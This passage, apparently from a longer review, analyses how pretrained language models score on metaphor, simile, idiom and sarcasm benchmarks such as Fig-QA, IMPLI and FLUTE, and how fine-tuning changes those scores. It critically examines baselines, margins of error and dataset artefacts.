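
The four continuations for a metaphor often disagreed. At least one was correct for 78.1% of metaphors, all four were correct for only 19.3%, and some contradicted others for 37.7%. If each continuation independently had a 50.8% chance of being correct, about 94% of metaphors would have at least one correct continuation and about 7% would have four. The correct continuations were instead concentrated on certain metaphors, so Davinci handled some metaphors fairly reliably and consistently failed on others.

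Davinci's 50.8% for free-text interpretations is not directly comparable with its 68.41% on multiple choice, where guessing alone gives 50%. Corrected for guessing, the multiple-choice score falls to about 37%, which is below the free-text score. Forward scoring might therefore have underestimated what Davinci could do. But the comparison is rough, because the markers accepted alternative readings and a free-text answer can also be right by luck. When a simile is about how bright something is, a model that writes either "very bright" or "not bright" will often be correct without interpreting the vehicle.

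### Which metaphors gained most from training?

Liu and colleagues labelled the test questions by the knowledge a reader needs. About 68% require knowledge of ordinary objects and animals, such as how strong plywood is. These include visual metaphors, which depend on things like colour and brightness and make up about 15% of the test. About 28% require social knowledge, such as how a child who forgot their homework feels. About 17% require cultural knowledge. In one of these, a construction project is as disastrous as either the 1981 musical *Cats* or the 2019 film based on it, so the reader has to know how audiences received each. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the categories overlap.

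The accuracies by category, in per cent, were as follows. There are no scores by category for BERT and RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

| Model | Objects | Visual | Social | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-neo, before | 56.38 | 55.62 | 56.01 | 62.10 |
| GPT-neo, after | 70.15 | 72.78 | 68.67 | 70.00 |
| GPT-3 Curie, before | 75.00 | 71.00 | 72.47 | 78.42 |
| GPT-3 Curie, after | 87.50 | 84.62 | 83.86 | 83.16 |
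| BERT, after | 87.37 | 92.31 | 84.18 | 77.37 |
| RoBERTa, after | 91.20 | 94.08 | 89.56 | 83.68 |
| People | 95.41 | 96.45 | 93.99 | 90.00 |

Both models improved least on cultural questions. GPT-neo gained about 8 points on them, compared with 13 to 17 in the other categories, and Curie gained about 5, compared with 11 to 14. Both had scored highest on cultural questions before fine-tuning, which left less room for improvement. But Curie also closed a smaller share of its gap to human performance on these questions (41%) than on the others (53% to 61%).

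Liu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of cultural references. Training on a metaphor about one film teaches a model nothing about another film, whereas training on metaphors about objects may carry over more easily. Kabra and colleagues explain their multilingual results similarly. In their tests, adding up to 50 pairs of examples in the target language usually raised scores by less than one point. If the explanation is right, fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and cannot supply facts missing from both its pretraining and the new examples.

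However, the evidence for a difference between categories is fairly weak. With only about 190 cultural questions, each score on them has a margin of error of roughly five to seven points. Curie's scores before fine-tuning are also hard to reconcile with the main results, since it scored at least 71% in every category but only 65.35% overall. Those category scores may come from a different run or prompt.

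RoBERTa's remaining errors fit the same pattern. After fine-tuning, it scored about two points below people on visual metaphors and more than six points below them on cultural ones. The volunteers also found cultural questions hardest, although the questions favour people who know the United States. When Kabra and colleagues translated 100 Fig-QA development sentences into each of French, Hindi and Japanese, they judged that 17% to 20% would not make sense in the target culture. One sentence described something as classic as pancakes for breakfast, which most people in Japan would take to mean that it is not classic.

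## How do BERT and RoBERTa do when the test is a missing word?

Without fine-tuning on similes, the larger RoBERTa picked the right word for 87.41% of the similes that He and colleagues took from teachers' quizzes and 78.97% of those they took from ordinary text. People scored 93.60% and 87.60%. Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's scores, whereas on Fig-QA it raised RoBERTa's score from 66.18% in the transfer test to 90.32%. The most likely reason for the difference is that RoBERTa had already learned to fill in missing words during pretraining. But the similes were also more familiar than Fig-QA's metaphors, which may explain part of it.

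### Building the questions

He and colleagues searched two large collections of English, the British National Corpus and iWeb, for phrases of the form "as … as a …". They also collected similes from 1,235 quizzes on the learning site Quizizz. Three annotators judged which sentences were similes. The final test has 775 similes from the two collections (the corpus set) and 858 from the quizzes. About half of the missing words describe a lasting quality, such as "innocent", or a temporary condition, such as "busy". The others describe sensations, sizes, colours, speeds, ages and emotions.

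Each question also needed three wrong answers, or distractors. He and colleagues gathered candidates that were opposites of the right answer or that described the topic, the vehicle or the action. They drew these from databases of word meanings and common-sense facts, and from the adjectives and adverbs that most often accompany the topic, vehicle or action in Wikipedia and in books. They put each candidate into the sentence, used the larger RoBERTa to turn the result into a list of numbers, and kept the three candidates whose lists were most similar to that of the original sentence. Three annotators then checked that the distractors were wrong, and the researchers replaced doubtful ones.

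For "The toddler was running around as ____ as a bee", the options were "busy", "yellow", "idle" and "messy". A model that considers only the vehicle (the bee) could choose "yellow", and one that considers only the topic (the toddler) could choose "messy". Other distractors are much weaker, such as "delicious" in a simile comparing a client to a newborn lamb.

Choosing distractors with RoBERTa probably made the test harder for RoBERTa than for BERT, because the wrong answers are the ones RoBERTa represents as most similar to the right one. RoBERTa still did better, so the choice of distractors is unlikely to explain its lead.

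### Scores before and after fine-tuning

The table gives accuracies in per cent, and guessing would score 25%. MIUWE is the best of four older methods, which choose an answer from statistics about which words occur together or in similar contexts.

| Model | Corpus, no fine-tuning | Corpus, fine-tuned | Quizzes, no fine-tuning | Quizzes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIUWE | 30.97 | – | 53.85 | – |
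| BERT, smaller | 64.13 | 67.74 | 74.36 | 82.05 |
| BERT, larger | 72.39 | 73.85 | 83.22 | 84.58 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 69.55 | 70.58 | 82.87 | 84.69 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 78.97 | 78.97 | 87.41 | 88.97 |
| People | 87.60 | – | 93.60 | – |

Only the smaller BERT gained much from fine-tuning, with 3.6 points on the corpus set and 7.7 on the quizzes. The other three models gained less than two points on either set. Fine-tuning closed a quarter of the larger RoBERTa's gap with human scores on the quizzes and none of it on the corpus set. On Fig-QA, it closed 85% of the gap.

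After correcting for guessing among four options, the larger RoBERTa scored about 72% on the corpus items and 83% on the quiz items before any fine-tuning. Its transfer score on Fig-QA, also corrected for guessing, is only 32%. A masked model can therefore do well on at least some figurative language without task fine-tuning if the test uses a format it already handles.

The small gains have two other possible explanations. The training similes came from old books and had no distractors, so they matched the test less closely than Fig-QA's training questions did. The similes may also be easier, since all state a property and many are stock phrases. A cleaner test would give the same model the same similes both as missing words and as a choice between whole sentences, but He and colleagues did not run one.

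RoBERTa may also be closer to an individual person than the table suggests. He and colleagues asked three people each question, on a random sample of 250, and scored the majority answer. A majority is usually more accurate than its members. If each person is right with probability *q* and their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three are right with probability

3*q*² − 2*q*³

A majority score of 93.6% then requires individuals to score only about 85%, and one of 87.6% requires about 78%. The larger RoBERTa matched or exceeded both of these individual scores without fine-tuning. But people tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions, so the typical individual probably scored between these estimates and the majority score. Majority voting didn't raise the Fig-QA human score, because each volunteer answered alone.

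### Which words the models use

To find out what the untuned models relied on, He and colleagues hid one part of each simile at a time. They replaced the topic, the vehicle or the comparator (the two words "as") with a marker for an unknown word, and replaced the action with a plain "is" or "am". These are the larger RoBERTa's accuracies:

| Hidden part | Corpus | Quizzes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.97 | 87.41 |
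| Action | 77.55 | 86.60 |
| One random word | 77.72 | 85.12 |
| Topic | 76.90 | 83.80 |
| Vehicle | 69.68 | 74.24 |
| Comparator | 54.97 | 60.84 |

Across all four models, hiding the comparator lowered scores by 18 to 28 points, hiding the vehicle by 9 to 19, and hiding the topic by 2 to 7. He et al. conclude that without "as … as" the models cannot recognize the sentence as a simile. But hiding the comparator also removes the words on both sides of the blank, which would make any missing word harder to predict. The random-word comparison removes only one word, usually farther from the blank, so it does not distinguish between these explanations.

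The vehicle result is more informative about interpretation. The models clearly use the vehicle, but they still scored between 55% and 74% with it hidden, far above chance. In one test sentence, Johan runs as ____ as a deer to the toilet after eating spicy gravy. A reader who cannot see "deer" can still work out that he runs fast. After correcting for guessing, the larger RoBERTa's quiz score falls from 83% to 66% when the vehicle is hidden, so most of its correct answers may not depend on interpreting the comparison.

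The topic matters little more than a random word. That is a weakness for a test of figurative language, because interpreting a simile should involve choosing the property that suits its topic.

### Training the model on the comparison itself

He and colleagues also designed a training method meant to bring the models closer to people. It borrows from work on databases of facts, where a program represents each thing and each relation as a list of numbers and learns to make "Paris" plus "capital of" come out close to "France". They treated the property as the relation between topic and vehicle, so that "lady" plus "slow" should come out close to "snail". The quantity that training reduces is

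loss = missing-word loss + α × (mean squared difference between topic + property and vehicle)

Here α sets how much weight the second part receives.

The paper's summary reports a gain of 8.58 points from this method. That is the smaller BERT's improvement on the quizzes, from 74.36% with no fine-tuning to 82.94%. Ordinary fine-tuning had already brought it to 82.05%, so the new objective added only 0.89 points. Its largest gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 1.51 points, for the smaller BERT on the corpus set, and the larger RoBERTa gained nothing there. (A more elaborate version added just under two points in one case.)

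The summary also reports a 1.37-point gain in classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The test set has only about 1,000 reviews, so the gain is about 14 reviews, which is within the margin of error. Neither result shows that this training taught the models something about similes that they didn't already know.

### Could the models be recalling stock phrases?

"As white as a ghost" is a set phrase, so a model trained on many examples of it can fill in "white" without inferring anything about ghosts or the frightened man in the sentence.

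BERT can recall fixed phrases. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) collected 814 idioms whose last word is hard to predict except from memory, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". They left out phrases like "raining cats and dogs", where "cats" suggests "dogs". With no options to choose from, the smaller BERT completed 28.3% of the idioms and the larger one 37.5%. A weaker memory of the phrase might be enough to choose the right word from four options.

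Comparing the two simile sets partly tests whether the models depend on recall. The quizzes contain more common expressions, with only 250 different vehicles in 858 sentences, whereas the corpus set has 522 in 775. If the models depended on recall, they should do better on the quizzes, and they did, by 8 to 13 points. But people also did better on the quizzes, by 6 points, and the quiz sentences are half as long on average, so they contain less irrelevant context. Familiar phrases may therefore explain only a few points of the difference. The comparison probably understates recall, though, because the corpus set must also contain many stock similes.

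Simple word association cannot account for the scores. MIUWE, which relies on how often pairs of words occur together, reached 53.85% on the quizzes but only 30.97% on the corpus set, barely above chance. The larger RoBERTa scored 48 points higher on the corpus set, so it must have used more than word-pair frequency, though this may have included memory of whole phrases.

The scores also depend heavily on whether the model is given answer options. In *Probing Simile Knowledge from Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022) gave the larger BERT the same kind of blank but let it choose from a whole vocabulary. Each of their 145 test items paired a topic and a vehicle, such as anger and fire, with properties that several people had suggested. BERT's first five guesses included an expected property or a synonym in 33.8% of cases, and its first ten did in 42.8%. "Good" was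 among its first 15 guesses for 72% of the items. BERT apparently falls back on common adjectives that suit almost any comparison, which well-chosen options prevent.

BERT also did worse on similes from conversation. *I run as fast as a rabbit, can you?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses 450 "as … as" similes from Reddit discussions, where the topic is sometimes in another person's message. With four options, the larger BERT scored 56.0%, and a version fine-tuned on similes by the method of He and colleagues scored 58.0%. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Ma and colleagues let BERT predict freely and then chose the option closest in meaning to its prediction. Fine-tuning again added only about two points, even though the starting score was low, so a lack of room for improvement cannot be the whole reason for the small gains.

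### Telling new metaphors from nonsense

Models can't interpret new metaphors by recalling stock phrases. In *A howling success or a working sea?*, Pedinotti, Di Palma and colleagues (2021) assembled 47 conventional and 53 creative metaphors and matched each with a literal and a nonsensical sentence. For example, they matched the conventional metaphor "I could almost taste victory" with the literal "I can taste ginger in this cake" and the nonsensical "I could almost wash victory". Twenty English speakers rated how meaningful the sentences were from 1 to 7. Literal sentences averaged 5.45, conventional metaphors 4.86, creative metaphors 3.69 and nonsensical sentences 2.7.

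The researchers then computed BERT's pseudo-log-likelihood for each sentence, without fine-tuning the model. The average scores were in the same order as the human ratings. The correlation between the two was about 0.5 for both sizes of BERT, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. The difference between creative metaphors and nonsense was statistically significant, but the differences between literal sentences and conventional metaphors, and between conventional and creative metaphors, were not.

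Most of the creative metaphors were probably not in BERT's training data, so it was not just repeating them. Pedinotti and colleagues suggest that it extends patterns from more common phrases. For example, it could rate "The sea whispered on the sand" as plausible because its training data included "whispering wind". This is a kind of generalisation, but it doesn't require BERT to infer what the sea was doing. BERT also gave "A smile is an ambassador" a better score than "A smile is a fishing man", but we can't tell from this whether it connects the first sentence with friendliness.

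Griciūtė, Tanti and Donatelli (2022), in *On the Cusp of Comprehensibility*, found the same order on a larger collection. They added 200 metaphors with matching literal sentences from psychological research, and made 200 nonsensical sentences, mostly by moving words between sentences or swapping them within one. For example, "Her orders were a sharp bark" became "His orders were a sharp crust". They also fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa to sort the sentences. It separated metaphors from nonsense with 75% accuracy, rising to 88% after they added more sentences of both kinds.

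The 75% is imprecise because the test portion contained about 60 sentences at most, which gives a margin of error of at least 11 points. The rise to 88% may not mean the model improved, because the extra nonsense came from a different collection and had much lower likelihood scores, so it was probably easier to spot.

A classifier that only counts words scored 22.5% at telling metaphors from nonsense, where guessing would score about 50%. Griciūtė and colleagues take this as evidence that the task requires more than vocabulary, but a score so far below chance suggests a pattern in the data. Because the researchers made the nonsense from the metaphors, a word that appeared in a metaphor during training may have tended to appear in nonsense during testing. RoBERTa could have picked up on some other trace of how the sentences were made, and the researchers warn that they cannot rule this out.

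The "nonsense" labels are also not always reliable. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) had people re-rate 200 sentences from five collections of supposedly unacceptable sentences, including this one. Only 45.5% counted as purely nonsensical, and this fell to 24.5% when a language model supplied a context. For example, "The building bounced through the party" makes sense if a guest is dressed as a building. A model that rates such a sentence as plausible is therefore not necessarily wrong. The percentages are rough, because the raters agreed only weakly with one another.

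### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes before it produces its output. BERT processes text in 12 layers (24 in the larger version), and each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token. Pedinotti and colleagues used these lists to test whether BERT represents what a metaphor means. For "The flowers nodded in the wind", they chose one group of words for the figurative meaning ("movement", "wave", "sway") and another for the literal meaning of nodding ("assent", "head", "greeting"). They counted BERT as right if its representation of the whole sentence was closer to the figurative group than to the literal one.

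The smaller BERT was right 61% of the time at its best layer and the larger one 63%. GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single list of numbers whatever the context, was right 47% of the time. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing interpretation, but the result is weak. With 100 metaphors, the margin of error is more than nine points, and the researchers picked the best layer after seeing the results. At its best layer, the larger BERT still got some sentences wrong, including "Lawyers are real sharks". When the researchers looked only at the metaphorical word, such as "nodded", no layer significantly favoured the figurative meaning.

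There is stronger evidence that the models represent whether a word is metaphorical. In *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh (2022) trained a small classifier to decide from a model's internal numbers whether a word was metaphorical or literal. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model called ELECTRA, without changing the models' parameters. If a simple classifier succeeds, those numbers probably contain the information. Half the examples in each of the four datasets were metaphorical, so guessing would score 50%.

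On one dataset, mostly of web text, the classifier scored 88.25% with BERT, 88.06% with RoBERTa, and 74.86% with a version of BERT whose parameters were random. The random version had learned nothing about language, so the classifier must have been learning which words tend to be metaphorical in the data. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 13 of the 38 points above chance. On another dataset, built around 51 verbs, pretraining added only about one point.

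The classifiers carried over well between languages when built on a multilingual model. After training on metaphors in English, Spanish, Persian or Russian, they scored 75% to 84% on the other three. They carried over less well between English datasets with different labelling rules. A classifier trained on the web text scored about 60% on verbs from the Amsterdam corpus, compared with 75% for one trained on those verbs. Classifiers evidently learn, in part, how one group labels metaphors. Neidlein, Wiesenbach and Markert (2020), in *An analysis of language models for metaphor recognition*, had already found that detection systems built on language models do much worse on unconventional metaphors. They attribute much of the systems' success to recognising established senses of particular words.

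Aghazadeh and colleagues found that information about whether a word is metaphorical was usually easiest to extract at layers 3 to 6 of 12. They argue that detecting a metaphor only requires detecting a contrast between a word's basic meaning and its context, as with "won" in "We won the argument", and that later layers lose the basic meaning. In the experiment by Pedinotti and colleagues, the smaller BERT came closest to the figurative meaning at layer 10. The two teams used different sentences and measures, but the difference in depth would make sense if interpreting a metaphor takes more processing than detecting one.

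## Do tests built on stories and on inference show the same need for training?

The need for training differed from test to test. RoBERTa picked the right continuation for about four in five passages from novels, but only after fine-tuning on thousands of similar questions. It needed only general training in natural language inference to judge whether a simile or metaphor implies a literal sentence. It accepted about two thirds of the false sentences that experts had written for idioms after the same general training, and adding idiom examples to the training data barely helped.

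### Choosing how a story continues

Chakrabarty, Choi and Shwartz (2021), in *It's not Rocket Science*, took passages of about 80 words, each ending in an idiom or a simile, from self-published novels. Crowdworkers were given each passage and the meaning of the expression, and wrote one plausible and one implausible next sentence. Choosing between the two had to depend on interpreting the expression, and neither sentence could reveal its meaning. In one passage, a boy admits to making a thousand dollars from a fixed fight, and another man laughs and calls that chicken feed. The plausible continuation is advice to the boy to hold out for more next time. The implausible one is a guess that the boy made more this way than he could have as a fighter.

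For the similes, the researchers found sentences that name the shared property and deleted it. For example, they removed "calm" from "He feels calm, like a high mountain lake". A model has to infer the calmness and then work out what is likely to come next. This is harder than the missing-word tests, where the right property was among the options.

The benchmark has 5,101 questions on 554 idioms and 4,996 questions on 520 similes, with about 30% of each set aside for testing. No idiom or simile appears in both the training and test questions, so a model can't learn the meaning of a test expression from the training set. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score about 50%.

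| Model | Training on this benchmark | Idioms | Similes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none | 53.6 | 53.7 |
| GPT-3 | none | 60.2 | 62.4 |
| UnifiedQA | none | 67.7 | 60.6 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 6 examples in the prompt | 54.1 | 51.7 |
| PET | 100 examples | 66.1 | 55.2 |
| RoBERTa | over 3,000 examples | 82.0 | 80.4 |
| RoBERTa, continuations only | over 3,000 examples | 65.0 | 67.9 |
| People | none | 92.0 | 95.0 |

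GPT-3 scored lower with examples in the prompt than without them, but the examples may not be the cause, because the way of answering also changed. In the zero-shot test, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two continuations. In the few-shot test, GPT-3 had to write the number of its choice. The prompt also had room for only six examples, because each one included a whole passage.

UnifiedQA is a three-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on 20 question-answering datasets, one of them about stories. It beat the much larger GPT-3 by more than seven points on idioms, though not on similes. Training on question answering therefore made up for some of the missing task training.

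PET fine-tunes a masked model to answer a question by filling in a missing word. Here, the model read a passage and a continuation, then had to complete "You are ____" with "right" or "wrong". After training on 100 examples, PET reached only 66.1% on idioms and 55.2% on similes, although masked models did well at filling in missing words in similes without any task training. The missing-word format apparently helps much more when the blank stands for the property a simile describes than when it stands for a verdict on a whole passage.

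Fine-tuned RoBERTa did far better than any of these, but part of its advantage has little to do with figurative language. The "continuations only" row is an answer-only baseline, a model trained and tested on the candidate answers without the passage. It scored 65.0% on idioms and 67.9% on similes, so the workers' plausible and implausible sentences must differ in tone or wording. Those differences alone were enough to produce about half of RoBERTa's improvement over guessing on idioms and nearly 60% of it on similes. GPT-3 had no chance to learn these differences, so its 22-point deficit on idioms overstates how much worse it was at interpretation.

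The passage still added 17 points on idioms and 12.5 on similes. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test RoBERTa with only the figurative expression removed, so some of that gain may come from the rest of the story.

The human scores are averages for two native English speakers, who saw no definitions. RoBERTa scored 10 points below the human average on idioms and almost 15 below on similes, compared with about four points below on Fig-QA. Task fine-tuning was necessary for a good score on this benchmark, but it did not bring RoBERTa close to human scores.

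### Adding common-sense knowledge

Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving RoBERTa extra statements to read. They took the idea from a 1999 study by Cooper of how learners of English interpret unfamiliar idioms. Guessing from context worked 57% of the time, and relying on literal meanings worked 22%.

They built one version of RoBERTa for each strategy. For the literal version, a separate language model trained on common-sense facts generated statements about the words in the idiom, or about the properties of a simile's vehicle. For the context version, a similar model read the earlier part of the passage and generated statements about the narrator's intentions, needs and feelings. RoBERTa then scored each continuation *C* twelve times, with a different statement in front of the passage each time, and chose the continuation with the higher total:

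score(C) = s₁(C) + s₂(C) + … + s₁₂(C)

In one passage, a woman says that a man "isn't up for grabs anymore". A statement linking "grabs" with holding on to something led RoBERTa to the right continuation, about other available bachelors. Another statement, that a grab desires making money, led it to the wrong continuation.

The gains in choosing were small. The literal version raised accuracy on idioms from 82.0% to 83.5% (about 23 of 1,542 questions) and on similes from 80.4% to 80.6% (about three questions). The context version scored 82.8% on idioms and 79.9% on similes. The researchers call the best idiom result significant, but they used a significance threshold of 7% rather than the customary 5%.

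Extra statements helped more when a model had to write the next sentence itself. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the plausible continuations, and crowdworkers judged what it wrote. Context statements raised the share of plausible continuations for idioms from 56% to 68%, compared with 80% for human-written ones. Literal statements raised the share for similes from 60% to 76%, compared with 88% for human-written ones. Each share is based on only 50 passages, so the margin of error is up to 14 points. Direct comparisons are more convincing. On 100 idiom passages, workers preferred the context version's sentence 45% of the time and plain GPT-2's 15% of the time. On 75 simile passages, they preferred the literal version's 47% of the time and plain GPT-2's 19%.

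This matches Cooper's finding that context is the better guide to idioms, but in the multiple-choice results the literal version did slightly better on them. Even with the extra statements, GPT-2 often took idioms literally. After a passage calling two people "thick as thieves", it wrote that they would always be looking for opportunities to steal. Conflict with the idiom accounted for 72% of the context version's implausible continuations. The workers judged only fine-tuned models, so their ratings can't show whether GPT-3 could have written good continuations without training.

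Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *IEKG*, later added knowledge about the idioms themselves. Three students wrote 56,315 short statements about 1,229 idioms, explaining, for example, why someone would do what the idiom describes or how others would see that person. The researchers turned these into sentences with blanks, such as one with a blank for the meaning of "a hair's breadth", and trained the language model BART to fill them in. BART's accuracy on the idiom passages rose from 52.63% to 77.79%. This score is not comparable with RoBERTa's 83.5%, because BART judged each continuation by itself instead of choosing between two.

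BART scored about 77.8% both on idioms that the students had covered and on idioms that they had not, so it can't have improved mainly by memorising definitions. The training may instead have taught it to look for a figurative meaning in any idiom.

### Inferring a literal sentence from a simile or metaphor

*Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment* tested the larger RoBERTa without fine-tuning it on the benchmark. The model had been trained on MNLI, a large general collection of sentence pairs labelled for inference. It had to decide whether a literal sentence followed from a figurative one, and scored 85.47% on 600 pairs with similes and 88.09% on 613 pairs with metaphors. Half the pairs in each set were true inferences, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. A much simpler model, which averages the representations of the words in each sentence, scored 51.17% and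 54.81% after training on the same collection. RoBERTa's pretraining must therefore account for much of its success.

MNLI contains some figurative language. In one pair, the premise compares praise from a stranger to a glass of water in a restaurant, which people drink warily if at all, and the hypothesis is that such praise can be taken lightly. RoBERTa may therefore have had a little practice with similes, although nobody selected MNLI's examples for that purpose.

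The pairs were also fairly easy. To make the metaphors, experts replaced one verb in a literal sentence, turning "The tax cut will help the economy" into "The tax cut will fertilize the economy". To make false inferences, the researchers replaced the literal verb with its opposite. A model then only has to match "fertilize" with "help" rather than with a word like "harm", and it may be able to do that from the positive tone alone. Many Fig-QA metaphors mean the opposite of the property they name, as with commitment as sturdy as plywood, and RoBERTa scored only 66.32% on Fig-QA after general NLI training.

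RoBERTa did worse on less conventional metaphors. It correctly inferred that fame had increased a woman's ego when the fame "kindled" it, but failed on a sentence about a night sky that "flurried" with a bombardment. These pairs have no human score, so it is unclear how far RoBERTa was from human performance.

The same study reports even higher scores on irony, but they are misleading. One set has 2,000 pairs of an ironic message and a rewording of what its author meant. Only 133 of the rewordings follow from the literal message, so a program that always answered "not entailed" would score

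1,867 / 2,000 = 93.35%

RoBERTa scored 93.42%, which is one or two questions better. In the other set, none of the 4,762 rewordings follow, so the same program would score 100%. RoBERTa scored 94.76%, getting about 250 pairs wrong.

Most rewordings contain a negation or an opposite, such as "disgusting" for "flattering", and RoBERTa can reject those without detecting any irony. In a direct test of irony recognition, which required judging whether "[Name] was ironic" followed from a tweet, it scored 52.81%, compared with 51.9% for always giving the more common answer. General inference training was enough for simple similes and metaphors, but these results give no evidence that it was enough for irony.

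### Why the same training failed on idioms

In *IMPLI*, Stowe, Utama and Gurevych (2022) gave models trained on MNLI a harder set of false inferences. Two graduate students in linguistics corrected dictionary definitions of 697 idioms, and a program replaced the idioms in sentences with these definitions, producing most of the roughly 24,000 automatically made pairs. The students also wrote about 1,800 pairs by hand.

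For a true inference, the second sentence restates the first in literal language. For some false inferences, the program took a sentence that used the phrase literally and replaced the phrase with the idiom's definition, so "There's a marina down in the docks" became "There's a marina down under scrutiny". For others, the students invented wrong meanings that might occur to someone who had never heard the idiom, such as "tailor" for "man of the cloth". They also wrote sentences that kept much of the wording but forced a different reading. For example, "The old girl finally kicked the bucket" does not imply that the girl kicked the bucket on the right.

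These are the larger RoBERTa's accuracies in per cent:

| Second sentence | Does it follow? | Idioms | Metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal paraphrase, automatic | yes | 86.6 | 93.6 |
| Literal paraphrase, handwritten | yes | 88.9 | 87.1 |
| Opposite of the idiom's meaning | no | 77.7 | – |
| Definition put in place of a literal use | no | 53.6 | – |
| Invented wrong meaning | no | 41.8 | – |
| Similar wording, handwritten | no | 34.8 | 84.0 |

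A model that accepted every sentence would score 100% on the true inferences and 0% on the false ones, so the two scores should be averaged. On the handwritten pairs, excluding the opposites, RoBERTa averages about 86% for metaphors and 62% for idioms. The smaller RoBERTa also did worse on idioms, scoring 31.1% on their handwritten false inferences and 81.8% on those for metaphors.

Stowe and colleagues attribute the good results on metaphors to how common metaphors are, which means the training data probably included the same or similar ones. The false sentences may also be easier to reject. Some change the subject, for instance from a gun that kicked into someone's shoulder to a mule that did. RoBERTa can reject that one because guns are not mules. But some idiom items also change a single word, as in "think twice" and "score twice", so this cannot explain the whole difference.

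Shared words partly explain the errors on idioms. Models trained for NLI tend to judge that a sentence follows from another if it repeats most of the same words, and on MNLI this is usually correct. The false sentences in IMPLI are often nearly identical to the originals, and RoBERTa wrongly judged that many of them followed. It did better when the false sentence contained the opposite of the idiom's meaning, because opposites are a sign that an inference is false.

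Adding idioms to the training data did not fix this. Stowe and colleagues added the automatically generated pairs to MNLI in stages, keeping one group of idioms out for testing. Accuracy on false inferences rose only slightly above chance. They conclude that language models are inherently limited in representing some figurative language. That seems too strong, since about one in ten of the added pairs were mislabeled in the researchers' own check.

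Zeng and colleagues later made much more progress by training models on their statements about idioms. They trained all their models on a balanced sample of IMPLI's automatic pairs. With MNLI training as well, BART scored 35.04% on the handwritten false inferences for idioms, about the same as RoBERTa. Training it on the idiom statements after MNLI raised that score to 68.11%, while its accuracy on true inferences stayed at 96%. Its overall accuracy was 83.75% with both MNLI and the idiom statements, but 62.40% without MNLI. BART therefore needed both general inference training and training specific to idioms.

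The order of training also mattered. When training on MNLI came after training on the idiom statements, the score on the handwritten false inferences fell to 32.81%. The general inference training may have restored the tendency to accept sentences with similar wording.

That habit would also cause the opposite mistake, rejecting true inferences that are worded differently. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, trained a large Google model, T5-XXL, on MNLI and tested it on inferences that a text implies but doesn't state. For example, if someone is asked to hang out later and replies "I could do with a stiff drink", the reply implies yes. T5 recognised 96.5% of inferences that followed directly from the wording, but only 52.8% of the implied ones. The researchers estimate that only 3.68% of the true inferences in MNLI are implied. Training on a different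 general collection, with 15.66% implied inferences, raised the score to 71.4%. The effect of general inference training thus depends on the examples in it.

### Does training on figurative inference do better?

*FLUTE* (Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues, 2022) compared training on general inference with training on figurative language. Its benchmark has about 9,000 pairs of a literal and a figurative sentence, each with a written explanation of why the two agree or conflict. GPT-3 drafted most of the literal sentences and all the explanations, and three experts checked and edited them. For "the assembly hall was now like a steam sauna", the agreeing sentence describes the hall as hot and moist, and the conflicting sentence as cold and dry. For sarcasm, crowdworkers rewrote complaints as mock praise, such as saying how pleasant it is to hear the neighbours argue.

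The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a three-billion-parameter T5 to give a label and an explanation. They trained one copy on 366,603 general inference examples with explanations from the e-SNLI dataset, and the other on 7,035 examples from FLUTE. The table shows each copy's label accuracy in per cent and crowdworkers' ratings of its explanations out of 100.

| Type | Labels, general training | Labels, FLUTE training | Explanations, general training | Explanations, FLUTE training |
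|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 60.6 | 91.6 | 34.2 | 85.3 |
| Simile | 61.2 | 62.8 | 43.6 | 84.9 |
| Metaphor | 81.8 | 73.3 | 55.3 | 80.2 |
| Idiom | 84.8 | 79.2 | 60.9 | 83.1 |

Training on figurative examples greatly improved the labels for sarcasm, barely changed those for similes, and worsened those for metaphors and idioms. Sarcasm makes up half the test, so accuracy over all 1,500 questions rose from about 68% to 82%. Without sarcasm, accuracy fell from about 76% to 72%. Each of the other types has only 250 questions, so the fall for idioms could be due to chance.

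The improvement on sarcasm may not involve much understanding. The researchers began with sentences about unpleasant situations, and every sarcastic sentence counts as contradicting the literal one, so a model could learn to answer "contradicts" whenever the second sentence sounds cheerful. Scores on similes may be low because 108 of the 750 similes came from Fig-QA and were chosen for being hard for RoBERTa.

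Models with general training did far better on idioms in FLUTE than in IMPLI. The false sentences in FLUTE conflict with the idiom's meaning instead of copying its words. For example, FLUTE pairs "grasp at straws" with a sentence about doing absolutely nothing to improve a bad situation. RoBERTa also did fairly well on opposites in IMPLI, at 77.7%.

Training on FLUTE improved T5's explanations for every type of figurative language. After general training alone, T5 often filled in a template, such as "If the camp life energized him, then he is not wilted." After training on FLUTE, it explained that to wilt something means to lose its energy or vitality. A model can evidently give the right label with a poor explanation. For metaphors and idioms, training on FLUTE improved only the explanations.

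When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained models to give the label alone, accuracy was 74.5% after general training and 90.5% after training on FLUTE. This is a clearer benefit from task training, but sarcasm could again account for most of it, because the results are not broken down by type. There is also no human score for comparison.

### Answering questions about reviews

In *FigurativeQA*, Rakshit and Flanigan (2022) tested whether figurative wording makes ordinary questions harder to answer. They selected 200 figurative and 200 literal passages from Amazon product reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews, and wrote a yes-or-no question about each. One review says an album "slays", and the question is whether the album is good. They also rewrote every figurative passage literally, so they could ask the same question about both versions.

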